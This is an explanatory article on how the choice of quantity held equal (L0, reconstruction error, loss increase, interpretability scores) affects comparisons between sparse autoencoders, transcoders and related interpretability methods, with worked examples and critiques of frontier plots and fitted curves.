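# How the quantity held equal affects comparisons between interpretability methods

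## What is compared, and in what units

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation, not just its inputs and outputs. Much of the field uses small auxiliary networks to rewrite a language model's internal state as a sum of a few parts from a dictionary of many thousands, in the hope that each part corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers have proposed many such methods since 2023. They usually argue for a new method by holding some quantity equal between it and an older one, most often the number of parts in use at once, and showing that the new method does better on another quantity, such as reconstruction accuracy. The quantity held equal is the matching axis, and the choice of axis can determine which method does better.

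### Why researchers break activations into parts

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token by an activation vector, a list of *d* numbers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

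A single unit, or neuron, often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity (discussed in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. It can do this if each concept has its own direction in the *d*-dimensional space, the directions are nearly at right angles, and few concepts are present at any one time, so that they seldom interfere. An activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set.

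Nobody has established the superposition hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were no more concepts than neurons. But Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) remark in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having even if the hypothesis were wrong.

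### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, attached to a single site in the model. It takes an activation vector *x* and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns *x* into *M* non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each number by its own direction (a column of the matrix $W_{dec}$) and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each of the *M* units is a latent, with an activation value and an output direction. Many papers call a latent a "feature", which makes it easy to confuse the latent with the concept it is supposed to represent.

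In the original design, researchers train the SAE to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the activation values multiplied by a constant λ. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active latents, but gradient descent cannot minimise that count because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Halving every activation value and doubling every output direction would lower the sum without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the directions at length one. The penalty also makes the activation values too small. For a single latent whose correct value is 1, with λ = 1, training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$. The minimum is at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE outputs half of what it should. This is called shrinkage, and several later designs set out to remove it.

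The common variants differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay on, given the encoder's raw values $W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$:

- ReLU SAEs, the original kind, set negative raw values to zero and rely on the penalty for sparsity.
- TopK SAEs keep the *K* largest values for each token and set the rest to zero, with no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the *B × K* largest values across a batch of *B* tokens, so that one token may use more latents than another; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
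- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, zero every value below it and leave every value above it untouched.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, change the loss instead: the first few latents must reconstruct *x* on their own, then a larger group containing them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary.

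### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A per-layer transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture, but it reads the input of an MLP and reconstructs that MLP's output. Its reconstruction loss is $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)\|_2^2$, where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. It can therefore stand in for the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this to trace how latents in different layers affect each other. The direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one on the same token is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its output direction with the later latent's input direction. This dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. No such fixed factor exists for SAEs on either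 side of an ordinary MLP.

A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent write to later layers as well. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open software library for training them, credits the design to the AI company Anthropic. The latents at layer *l′* read the MLP input there, and the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer *l* sums the contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{dec}^{\,l' \to l}\, a^{l'} ,$$

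where $a^{l'}$ holds the latent activations at layer *l′*. A model with *L* layers needs *L(L+1)/2* decoders, which comes to 666 for a model with 36 layers.

According to *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the three tools differ only in their inputs and outputs. So an SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder may both have an error of 20 percent, but these are errors in reconstructing two different things.

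### Sparsity, size and error

**L0** is the average number of latents active on one token, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. **Width** is the total number of latents, *M*. The SAEs trained for *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) have widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000, so even the densest leave most of their latents off on any given token.

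The simplest measure of error is the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, which some researchers also divide by the number of dimensions. Its size depends on how large the activations happen to be, and this varies from layer to layer. The **fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** corrects for that:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

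where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU of 1 is no better than giving the average every time. For a transcoder, the MLP output takes the place of *x* in the formula. Zhuo and colleagues compute the FVU of a cross-layer transcoder for each layer and take the mean.

FVU treats every part of the error alike, whether or not the rest of the model makes use of it. To find out how much the error matters to the model, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activations, let the model finish its computation, and measure its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If $L_{orig}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{rec}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place and $L_{zero}$ the loss with the activations set to zero, then

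$$\text{loss increase} = L_{rec} - L_{orig}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{rec}}{L_{zero} - L_{orig}} .$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2, and the loss with the activations set to zero is 13.0. Loss recovered is (13.0 − 3.2) / (13.0 − 3.0) = 0.98, close to a perfect 1. But the loss still rose by 0.2. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct next token fell by about 18 percent. The score is high because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

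Real cases can be more extreme. The table compares the worked example with three ReLU SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. They used these SAEs as baselines for their Gated SAE, a design that separates choosing which latents are active from estimating how strongly they activate.

| Site | Original loss | With reconstruction | Set to zero | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
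|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 2.5426 | 3.1947 | 30.3588 | 0.6521 | 0.977 |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.5426 | 2.5601 | 2.5878 | 0.0175 | 0.612 |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 2.5426 | 2.3971 | 3.0819 | −0.1455 | 1.270 |

The residual-stream SAE scores far better than the MLP SAE on loss recovered, but it raises the model's loss about 37 times as much. Removing one MLP barely hurts the model, so the MLP's SAE has little loss to recover, whereas zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that point. In the last row, the model unexpectedly predicts better with the reconstruction than without it. The researchers found that their text differed from Gemma's training data, and that replacing this attention output with its average also lowered the loss. Another SAE at the same site scored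 121 percent with an L0 of 0.0, which means it output little more than a constant.

Within one site, on one model and one set of text, the two measures always rank methods the same way, because $L_{orig}$ and $L_{zero}$ are the same for every method. Loss recovered only makes the gap look smaller. In the worked example, a rival scoring 0.96 would increase the loss twice as much. Between sites or models, loss recovered is unreliable, and loss increase is more informative.

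### The automated interpretability score

None of these quantities measures whether a person could understand a latent. Human raters can judge that, but they are slow. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, reports 405 ratings by five raters, covering five latents from each of 81 SAEs. Most researchers now use a language model as the rater.

The procedure that Karvonen and colleagues follow is typical. A language model sees passages on which a latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second call to a language model then receives the description and 14 new passages in shuffled order: two on which the latent is most active, two drawn with a preference for stronger activation, and ten drawn at random. It predicts which of them activate the latent. The score is the share of predictions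 that are correct, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_m = y_m),$$

with $y_m$ equal to 1 if the latent is active on passage *m* and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_m$ the prediction. The score for an SAE comes from a sample of 1,000 of its latents.

Other versions give the judge a different task. In "fuzzing", as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. In simulation, the judge predicts an activation value for each token, and for the JumpReLU SAEs Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the correlation between those predictions and the true values. Scores of 0.8 in two papers are therefore often in different units.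 *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that such choices in setting up the scoring pipeline dominate the variance in the score.

A score also needs a baseline. If none of the ten random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 0.71, without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined this problem in four public pipelines and reported that a small scorer trained without descriptions reached 83 percent of the score of the same model trained with them. Even a high score does not prove that training found anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), BatchTopK SAEs whose latent directions had to stay near their random starting values averaged 0.88, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. As an alternative to scoring written descriptions, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*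 (2025) introduced two methods that assess the latents directly, to keep the way a description is generated from affecting the assessment.

### Matched comparisons

Every method described here has a setting that trades sparsity against error. The setting is the penalty constant λ for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and *K* for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Changing it can matter more than changing the method. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained one ReLU SAE that reached an L0 of 10.4 with a loss increase of 1.39. Another, trained with a third of the penalty, reached an L0 of 46.4 with a loss increase of 0.35, which is smaller by a factor of four. If the two SAEs had different names, a reader who looked only at the loss could mistake the second for a much better method.

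A matched comparison guards against this by holding one quantity equal between two methods and comparing them on another. Researchers train each method at several settings and plot a curve of error against L0. They can then compare error at a fixed L0, or L0 at a fixed error. For JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed L0 and compared loss increase, and found that JumpReLU did as well as or better than TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The earlier headline result for Gated SAEs instead compared sparsity at a fixed error, and found that they need about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. When one method's whole curve of best settings (its Pareto frontier) lies entirely below the other's, both comparisons favor the same method.

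The same approach works when one of the methods is not a trained dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with the model's own MLP neurons at equal L0, keeping only some of the neurons. It measured the replacement score, which is higher when latents or neurons carry more of a traced computation and leftover error carries less. At an L0 between 10 and 100, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

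Matching the number of active latents can be difficult. Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, aiming for 360 active latents per token over all layers. The JumpReLU version stalled at 452 and had an FVU of 32.17 percent, against 27.07 percent for their own method at 360. This mismatch doesn't undermine the conclusion, since JumpReLU used more latents and still did worse. A BatchTopK version fell to 289 active latents once a fixed threshold replaced the batch rule, with an FVU of 29.04 percent, while a version that applied TopK separately in each layer had 27.64 percent at 360. Because the BatchTopK version was sparser but less accurate, those two runs don't show which method is better. During training, when the BatchTopK version used 360 latents, its FVU was 26.98 percent, the lowest of all.

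Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone proposing a new SAE to train it and the SAEs it is compared with at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many of the measures in their suite vary with sparsity regardless of the SAE's design. Equal L0 alone does not make a comparison fair. They point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1. It could do this by giving each activation vector its own latent, which would explain nothing.

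## When two matched comparisons agree and when they reverse

On a plot of error against L0, each method's curve falls from left to right, because an SAE with more active latents can usually reconstruct more accurately. A researcher compares two methods at equal L0 by reading along a vertical line, where the lower curve is better, and at equal error by reading along a horizontal line, where the curve further to the left is better.

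### Why a lower curve wins both ways

Let $e_A(s)$ be the error of method A at an L0 of $s$, and $e_B(s)$ the error of method B. Suppose that both curves fall steadily and that A's lies below B's at every L0 that both methods reach. At equal L0, A wins by assumption. For equal error, take any error $\varepsilon$ that both methods reach, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the L0 values at which they reach it. If B needed no more latents than A, so that $s_B \le s_A$, then

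$$\varepsilon = e_A(s_A) \le e_A(s_B) < e_B(s_B) = \varepsilon .$$

The first inequality holds because A's curve falls, and the second because A's curve lies below B's. Together they imply $\varepsilon < \varepsilon$, which is impossible, so A must need fewer latents than B. The same argument with L0 and error swapped proves the converse.

The two comparisons agree on the winner, but the margin can look very different. Suppose error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$. A method that needs half as many latents at equal error has only 29 percent lower error at equal L0. If error falls more slowly, in proportion to $s^{-1/4}$, a method that needs half as many latents has only 16 percent lower error. When the error curve is flat, a researcher can therefore make an improvement sound larger by holding error equal.

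The winner can change only if one of the assumptions fails: the curves cross, some of the points do not show a method at its best, or one of the comparisons involves a quantity on neither axis.

### Curves that cross

Suppose method A has errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 at L0 values of 20, 50 and 100, and method B has errors of 0.36, 0.20 and 0.10. Joining the points with straight lines gives these results:

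| Quantity held equal | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 of 20 | error 0.30 | error 0.36 | A |
| L0 of 50 | error 0.20 | error 0.20 | tie |
| L0 of 100 | error 0.15 | error 0.10 | B |
| Error of 0.30 | L0 of 20 | L0 of about 31 | A |
| Error of 0.20 | L0 of 50 | L0 of 50 | tie |
| Error of 0.15 | L0 of 100 | L0 of about 75 | B |

One researcher holds L0 at 20 and reports that A is better. Another holds error at 0.15 and reports that B is better, because B needs about 75 active latents where A needs 100. They disagree because their comparisons fall on opposite sides of the point where the two methods' curves cross, at an L0 of 50 and an error of 0.20. A wins at any L0 below 50 and any error above 0.20, and B wins beyond that point. Either researcher could have reached the opposite result without changing the quantity held equal, since the first would have picked B at an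 L0 of 100 and the second would have picked A at an error of 0.30. A study that stopped at an L0 of 50 would have reported that A never does worse than B.

Curves from real experiments do cross. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at L0 values of about 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at all three, but it did less damage to the model's next-token predictions only at 16. So at an L0 of 32, which method is better depends on the measure of error. On GPT-2 Small, a smaller model, BatchTopK did better on both measures at every L0 tested.

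Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report another crossing in *Aligned Training*. Their method forces the encoder and decoder directions of each latent to have a dot product of one, and they report better reconstruction across two models, three widths and four penalty strengths. They also tested spurious correlation removal, which measures whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender. On Gemma 2 2B, standard training did marginally better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training led by a growing margin above that. Their suggestion that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective doesn't fit this result, because an SAE becomes less selective as L0 rises. The crossing is also weak evidence, because Chanin advises against using this test at all in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, having checked, among other things, how much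 scores change when the same SAE is scored again.

### Points off the frontier

A poorly tuned run can produce a reversal even when the true frontiers never cross. Suppose A has errors of 0.30 and 0.20 at L0 values of 20 and 50, and B has errors of 0.36 and 0.26, so A is better at equal L0. A well-tuned A would reach an error of 0.26 at an L0 of about 32. But if the only run of A near that error is poorly tuned and has an L0 of 70, a comparison at equal error favors B, which has an L0 of 50.

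An SAE can also land off the frontier when a researcher runs it at a sparsity it wasn't trained for. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 128 active latents and then lowered the number after training. The SAEs performed badly after the change, and many of their latents became almost dead, meaning they were active less than once in 100,000 tokens. A TopK SAE trained at 128 and cut to 32 is therefore a poor measure of how well TopK can perform at 32.

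Balagansky and colleagues proposed a single SAE for all these sparsity levels. Its training loss averages the reconstruction errors from using only the strongest latent, the strongest two, and so on up to 128. Comparing it only with the cut-down SAEs would have exaggerated its advantage. They also trained separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at 32, 64 and 128, and the single SAE matched or beat these too, which is much better evidence for their proposal.

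At a few of the sites where Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs, the plotted frontier rises in places where it should fall, which they attribute to difficulties in training. Where the frontier rises, a run with more active latents has a larger error than a sparser run of the same method. The frontier may then pass through the same error at two or more L0 values, in which case a comparison at equal error has no single answer until the researcher drops or repeats the bad run.

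### How to report a frontier

Matching at a single L0 gives one point per method, which can't show whether the ranking reverses at another L0. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares several designs at a target L0 of about 380. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, with actual L0s of 383 and 381, are close enough to compare directly, and their FVUs are 0.014 and 0.027. The standard SAE has an FVU of 0.101, but its L0 is only 346, so it is less closely matched. Top-AFA sets its own L0 and ended up at 1,184 with an FVU of 0.009. *ClasSAE* is right to leave it out of the ranking, because no other design had a similar L0.

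To draw a frontier, researchers need to test several settings of each method, as Karvonen and colleagues also advise, and plot each SAE at the L0 it actually reached. Bussmann and colleagues criticize the original evaluation of JumpReLU SAEs for using whichever SAEs came closest to the desired L0, and so comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem with a controller that adjusts the sparsity penalty during training until the SAE reaches the target L0. They trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each, and drew the standard deviation as a band around each curve. Without such a band, readers cannot tell whether a small gap between two curves would appear again if the SAEs were retrained.

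Both methods also need equally careful tuning. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds penalties to TopK SAEs that are meant to make each latent respond to a single concept, a property called monosemanticity. For each setting, it searches for the penalty strength that gives the highest monosemanticity score without making the reconstruction error worse than plain TopK's. This is a sensible way to hold L0 equal, cap the error and compare a third quantity. But plain TopK has no penalty strength to search over, so only the new method gets several attempts at a high monosemanticity score. The paper chooses the strength on one set of data and reports results mostly on another, which reduces this advantage but doesn't give the baseline the same number of attempts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead adjusted their comparison of Gated and ReLU SAEs in the baseline's favor. They gave the ReLU SAEs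 50 percent more latents because a Gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times as much compute to train.

The ranking holds only over the range that both methods cover. The single SAE that Balagansky and colleagues trained did at least as well as the others up to an L0 of 128, the highest used in its training. Beyond that, the BatchTopK SAEs' reconstructions kept improving up to an L0 of about 512, and the order at 512 could not have been predicted from the curves below 128.

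### Log axes and fitted curves

Frontier plots become hard to read when five or six curves lie close together, and they do not give a single number for the size of an improvement. A forum post, *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, proposes fitting a formula to each curve. Its author plots a "performance hit" against 1/L0. The hit is the loss increase divided by the loss increase from replacing the activations with their average:

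$$h = \frac{L_{rec} - L_{orig}}{L_{mean} - L_{orig}} .$$

In the post's main example, each method's points lie close to a straight line, and Gated SAEs are better than ReLU SAEs by a factor of about 2.7 when we compare the lines.

A straight line cannot be right everywhere. The hit should approach 0 as L0 grows and 1 as L0 shrinks to nothing, but a fitted line need not pass through the origin and never levels off. A power law passes through the origin but does not level off either. The author prefers a Hill curve, a formula from biology that does both:

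$$h = \frac{x^n}{x^n + K^n}, \qquad x = \frac{1}{L0}.$$

Here *K* is the value of 1/L0 at which the hit is one half, and *n* controls the steepness. For the residual stream, the fitted values are *K* = 1.04 and *n* = 1.01 for ReLU SAEs, and *K* = 6.28 and *n* = 0.816 for Gated SAEs. Across three kinds of site, the post reports that *K* is about 5 to 6 times as large for Gated SAEs as for ReLU SAEs.

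That factor is a poor guide to performance in practice, because the parameters of a fitted curve can describe regions with no measured points. A *K* of 6.28 means that a Gated SAE would do half the maximum damage at an L0 of 0.16, or about one active latent for every six tokens, and nobody would use such an SAE. On the fitted curves, ReLU SAEs do about 2.3 times as much damage as Gated SAEs at an L0 of 20, and about 1.8 times as much at an L0 of 100. The curves would cross at an L0 of around 2,000, far outside the range that either fit can support.

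In the comments, one reader recommended logarithmic scales on both axes instead. The author agreed for L0 and mean squared error, but thought it odd to take the logarithm of cross-entropy loss, which is already a kind of logarithm. The author had also found that such plots generally looked worse over a broad range of penalties. The reader replied that the logarithm should be taken of the loss increase, and that researchers who study how loss falls with model size routinely do something similar.

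Subtracting the original loss makes differences much easier to see on a log scale. If the original loss is 3.0, losses of 3.1 and 3.2 appear at almost the same height, while the loss increases of 0.1 and 0.2 differ by a factor of two. The increase can't be plotted on a log scale when a reconstruction improves the model's predictions, as one of the Gemma-7B attention SAEs did, because it is then negative. Changing an axis's scale preserves the order of values, so it can't create or remove a crossing at a measured L0, but it does affect estimates between measured points. In the worked example, joining B's points on log axes gives about 67 latents at an error of 0.15, compared with 75 on linear axes.

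### What "Pareto dominates" leaves out

One SAE Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both plotted quantities and better on at least one. One method dominates another if, for every setting of the second, some setting of the first gives an SAE that Pareto-dominates the second's. By the argument above, the dominant method is better both at equal L0 and at equal error, for the model, layer and text tested. It may not be better on quantities that aren't plotted.

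Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured one such quantity in concept bottleneck models. These are image classifiers that first score a list of named concepts, such as "wing color black", and then predict the label from those scores. The model switches off most concepts for each image to keep the explanation short. Researchers usually judge such models by accuracy and sparsity, here the share of concepts switched off. Panousis and Marcos added precision, the share of active concepts that human annotators had marked as present in the image.

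The experiments used photographs of 200 bird species with 312 annotated attributes. Some models got their concept scores from a predictor trained on the annotations, and others got them from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text and was not trained on the annotations. The table gives results for two of the methods used to switch concepts off.

| Method | Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision |
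|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 penalty | CLIP | 76.6% | 0.838 | 0.148 |
| ℓ0 penalty | Trained predictor | 73.5% | 0.821 | 0.331 |
| Bernoulli | CLIP | 69.7% | 0.955 | 0.196 |
| Bernoulli | Trained predictor | 69.6% | 0.962 | 0.527 |

With the ℓ0 penalty, the CLIP version beats the trained predictor on both accuracy and sparsity. But only 7 or 8 of the roughly 51 concepts it keeps active per image are right, compared with about 18 of 56 for the trained predictor. The Bernoulli pair is almost perfectly matched on accuracy and sparsity, yet precision still differs by a factor of 2.7. CLIP is close to guessing when it scores these attributes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.54 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.88 for the trained predictor. The classifier evidently finds patterns in CLIP's scores that separate the species, even though the scores have little to do with the concepts they are named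 after.

Each row is a single setting, and the dominance disappears with a larger CLIP model. There, the ℓ0 version using CLIP scores is more accurate but very slightly less sparse. The loss of precision is just as large, at 0.153 against 0.339.

Panousis and Marcos conclude that researchers should replace the frontier with a single score, the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and precision, which they call Clarity. Clarity is 0.32 for the CLIP version with the ℓ0 penalty and 0.54 for the trained predictor. Researchers could instead keep the frontier and add precision as a third axis, in which case neither model would dominate the other. Panousis and Marcos object that a model with no precision could still be on the frontier if it had the best accuracy. They are right, and this is a good reason not to treat every point on a frontier as acceptable. But a single score doesn't show which component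 is low, and someone has to choose the weights.

They also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts alone whether a model had classified an image correctly. People's average confidence in a model correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. The published p-values imply that these correlations rest on only eight models, which is too few to show that the combined score is better than precision alone.

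We don't know a language model's true concepts, so researchers can measure this kind of failure in SAEs directly only on synthetic data, where they choose the true directions themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated synthetic data from 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the data best but recovered the true directions poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the directions better, though their reconstructions were worse. When the researchers packed the directions into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the directions less well. It apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions.

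A smaller experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gave a similar result. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 12.9 had about a tenth of the reconstruction error of ReLU-type SAEs with L0 values of 10.7 and 14.7, a gap far larger than the spread over three seeds. But it had no visible advantage in finding the true directions. It closely matched 11 percent of those that the toy model represented well, against 23 and 15 percent for the others, differences within or close to the noise. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another problem that reconstruction metrics don't measure. TopK explained more variance than the paper's own method at every sparsity level, but some of its latents were near-duplicates, and at an L0 of about 128 a tenth of the latents carried 86 percent of the total activation.

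A frontier plot can rank a correct SAE below an incorrect one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made toy data from 50 true directions, with an average of 11 active at a time. They built an SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5, which gave a mean squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 had a lower error, 2.73, although its latents were mixtures of several directions. Directions that tend to occur together can share a latent, which lowers the error when the SAE can't activate enough latents to represent each one separately. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the true directions exactly.

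A companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, rejects the assumption that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had found smooth trade-off curves, with no bend to mark a natural L0, and took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, while noting that it would take many more experiments to confirm. The toy data were built with a correct L0, so they prove only that one can exist. If language models have one too, two SAEs matched at the wrong L0 may both be wrong, and the one with the lower reconstruction error may be further from the correct decomposition.

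## Holding sparsity equal: what counts as one active part

When two SAEs have the same width and read the same activations, an L0 of 50 means much the same for both. But researchers also match L0 between methods whose latents perform different amounts of computation, and between dictionaries of very different widths. In these cases, equal L0 does not imply that the two explanations are equally simple.

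### Latents that write to several layers

Suppose a four-layer model has a transcoder with 10 active latents reading the MLP input at each layer. If it is a per-layer transcoder, each reconstruction is a sum of 10 latents. If it is a cross-layer transcoder, the reconstruction at layer 4 also includes the active latents from layers 1 to 3, so it is a sum of 40.

| Transcoder | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average per reconstruction | Active latents in all |
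|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, 10 read at each layer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Cross-layer, 10 read at each layer | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Cross-layer, 4 read at each layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 16 |

Counting active latents over the whole model makes the first two equally sparse, while counting them per reconstruction matches the first with the third, which has fewer than half as many active latents in total. With *k* latents at each of *L* layers, a cross-layer reconstruction sums *k(L+1)/2* latents on average, so the two counts differ more in deeper models. At 36 layers and 10 latents per layer, the average is 185.

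Zhuo and colleagues gave their cross-layer transcoders a budget of 360 active latents for the whole model, equal to 10 for each of 36 layers. Their own method pools the latents of all layers and keeps the 360 with the largest output, and the active latents were unevenly spread across layers. Layer 16, one of the hardest to reconstruct, had 14.36 on average. Layer 3 had 13.8 although it is easy to reconstruct, probably because an early latent can write to every later layer with little extra overhead. Layer 36 had only 0.90, but its reconstruction can draw on all 360. Neither 0.90 nor 360 is comparable with the 10 active latents of a per-layer transcoder. The whole-model total is a fair unit for comparing cross-layer transcoders with each other, which is how Zhuo and colleagues used it.

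Latents in cross-layer transcoders send much of their output to later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured this share, by vector length, in two public cross-layer transcoders, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. It was generally above 80 percent for latents that do not resemble a single MLP neuron, and around half for a distinct group of neuron-like latents in late layers.

Training can encourage a latent to write to many layers, because a common sparsity penalty is roughly the same however many layers the latent writes to. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), the penalty for a latent with activation $z$ is $\tanh(C\,z\,\|w\|)$, where $w$ is the latent's output directions for all layers joined into one vector and $C$ is a constant. Suppose $C\,z\,\|w\|$ is 3 for a latent that writes to one layer. Its penalty is then 0.995.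 If it wrote equally strongly to four layers, the length of $w$ would double and the penalty would rise to 0.99999. Four separate latents, each with the original penalty, would add up to 3.98.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this kind of saving can make an explanation wrong. In a toy model that computes Boolean functions in a known way, cross-layer transcoders matched the outputs but replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits. Widely used sparsity penalties could favor this replacement. In real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behavior, but this evidence is preliminary and comes from a one-week project. If the problem is common, a cross-layer transcoder may be sparser partly because it leaves out steps that the model performs.

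### Counting modules, ranks and parameters

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts, rather than its activations, so it needs a different unit for counting active parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction. On average, 205 pieces are active at each token, which is about 51 per layer or 8.5 per weight matrix. A researcher could reasonably report any of these three numbers as L0. The total and per-layer counts also include pieces from attention, which a transcoder does not decompose.

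A rank-one piece is at least similar to a latent. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a parameter decomposition in which each latent's input and output directions form one rank-one piece, which is active whenever the latent is. This suggests using rank as a common unit for counting active parts.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, already charge for rank. They split a network's weights into components that add up to the original, and each component may have any rank and extend over several layers. Counting active components would be useless on its own, because a single component containing the whole network would reproduce every output with an L0 of 1. So they also try to minimize

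$$\sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l} \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}),$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component *c* is active on input *x* and 0 if not, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of the component that lies in weight matrix *l*. In training they use a smooth substitute for the rank, calculated from the matrix's singular values. They tested the method on three toy models, where it recovered the known mechanisms up to a small error.

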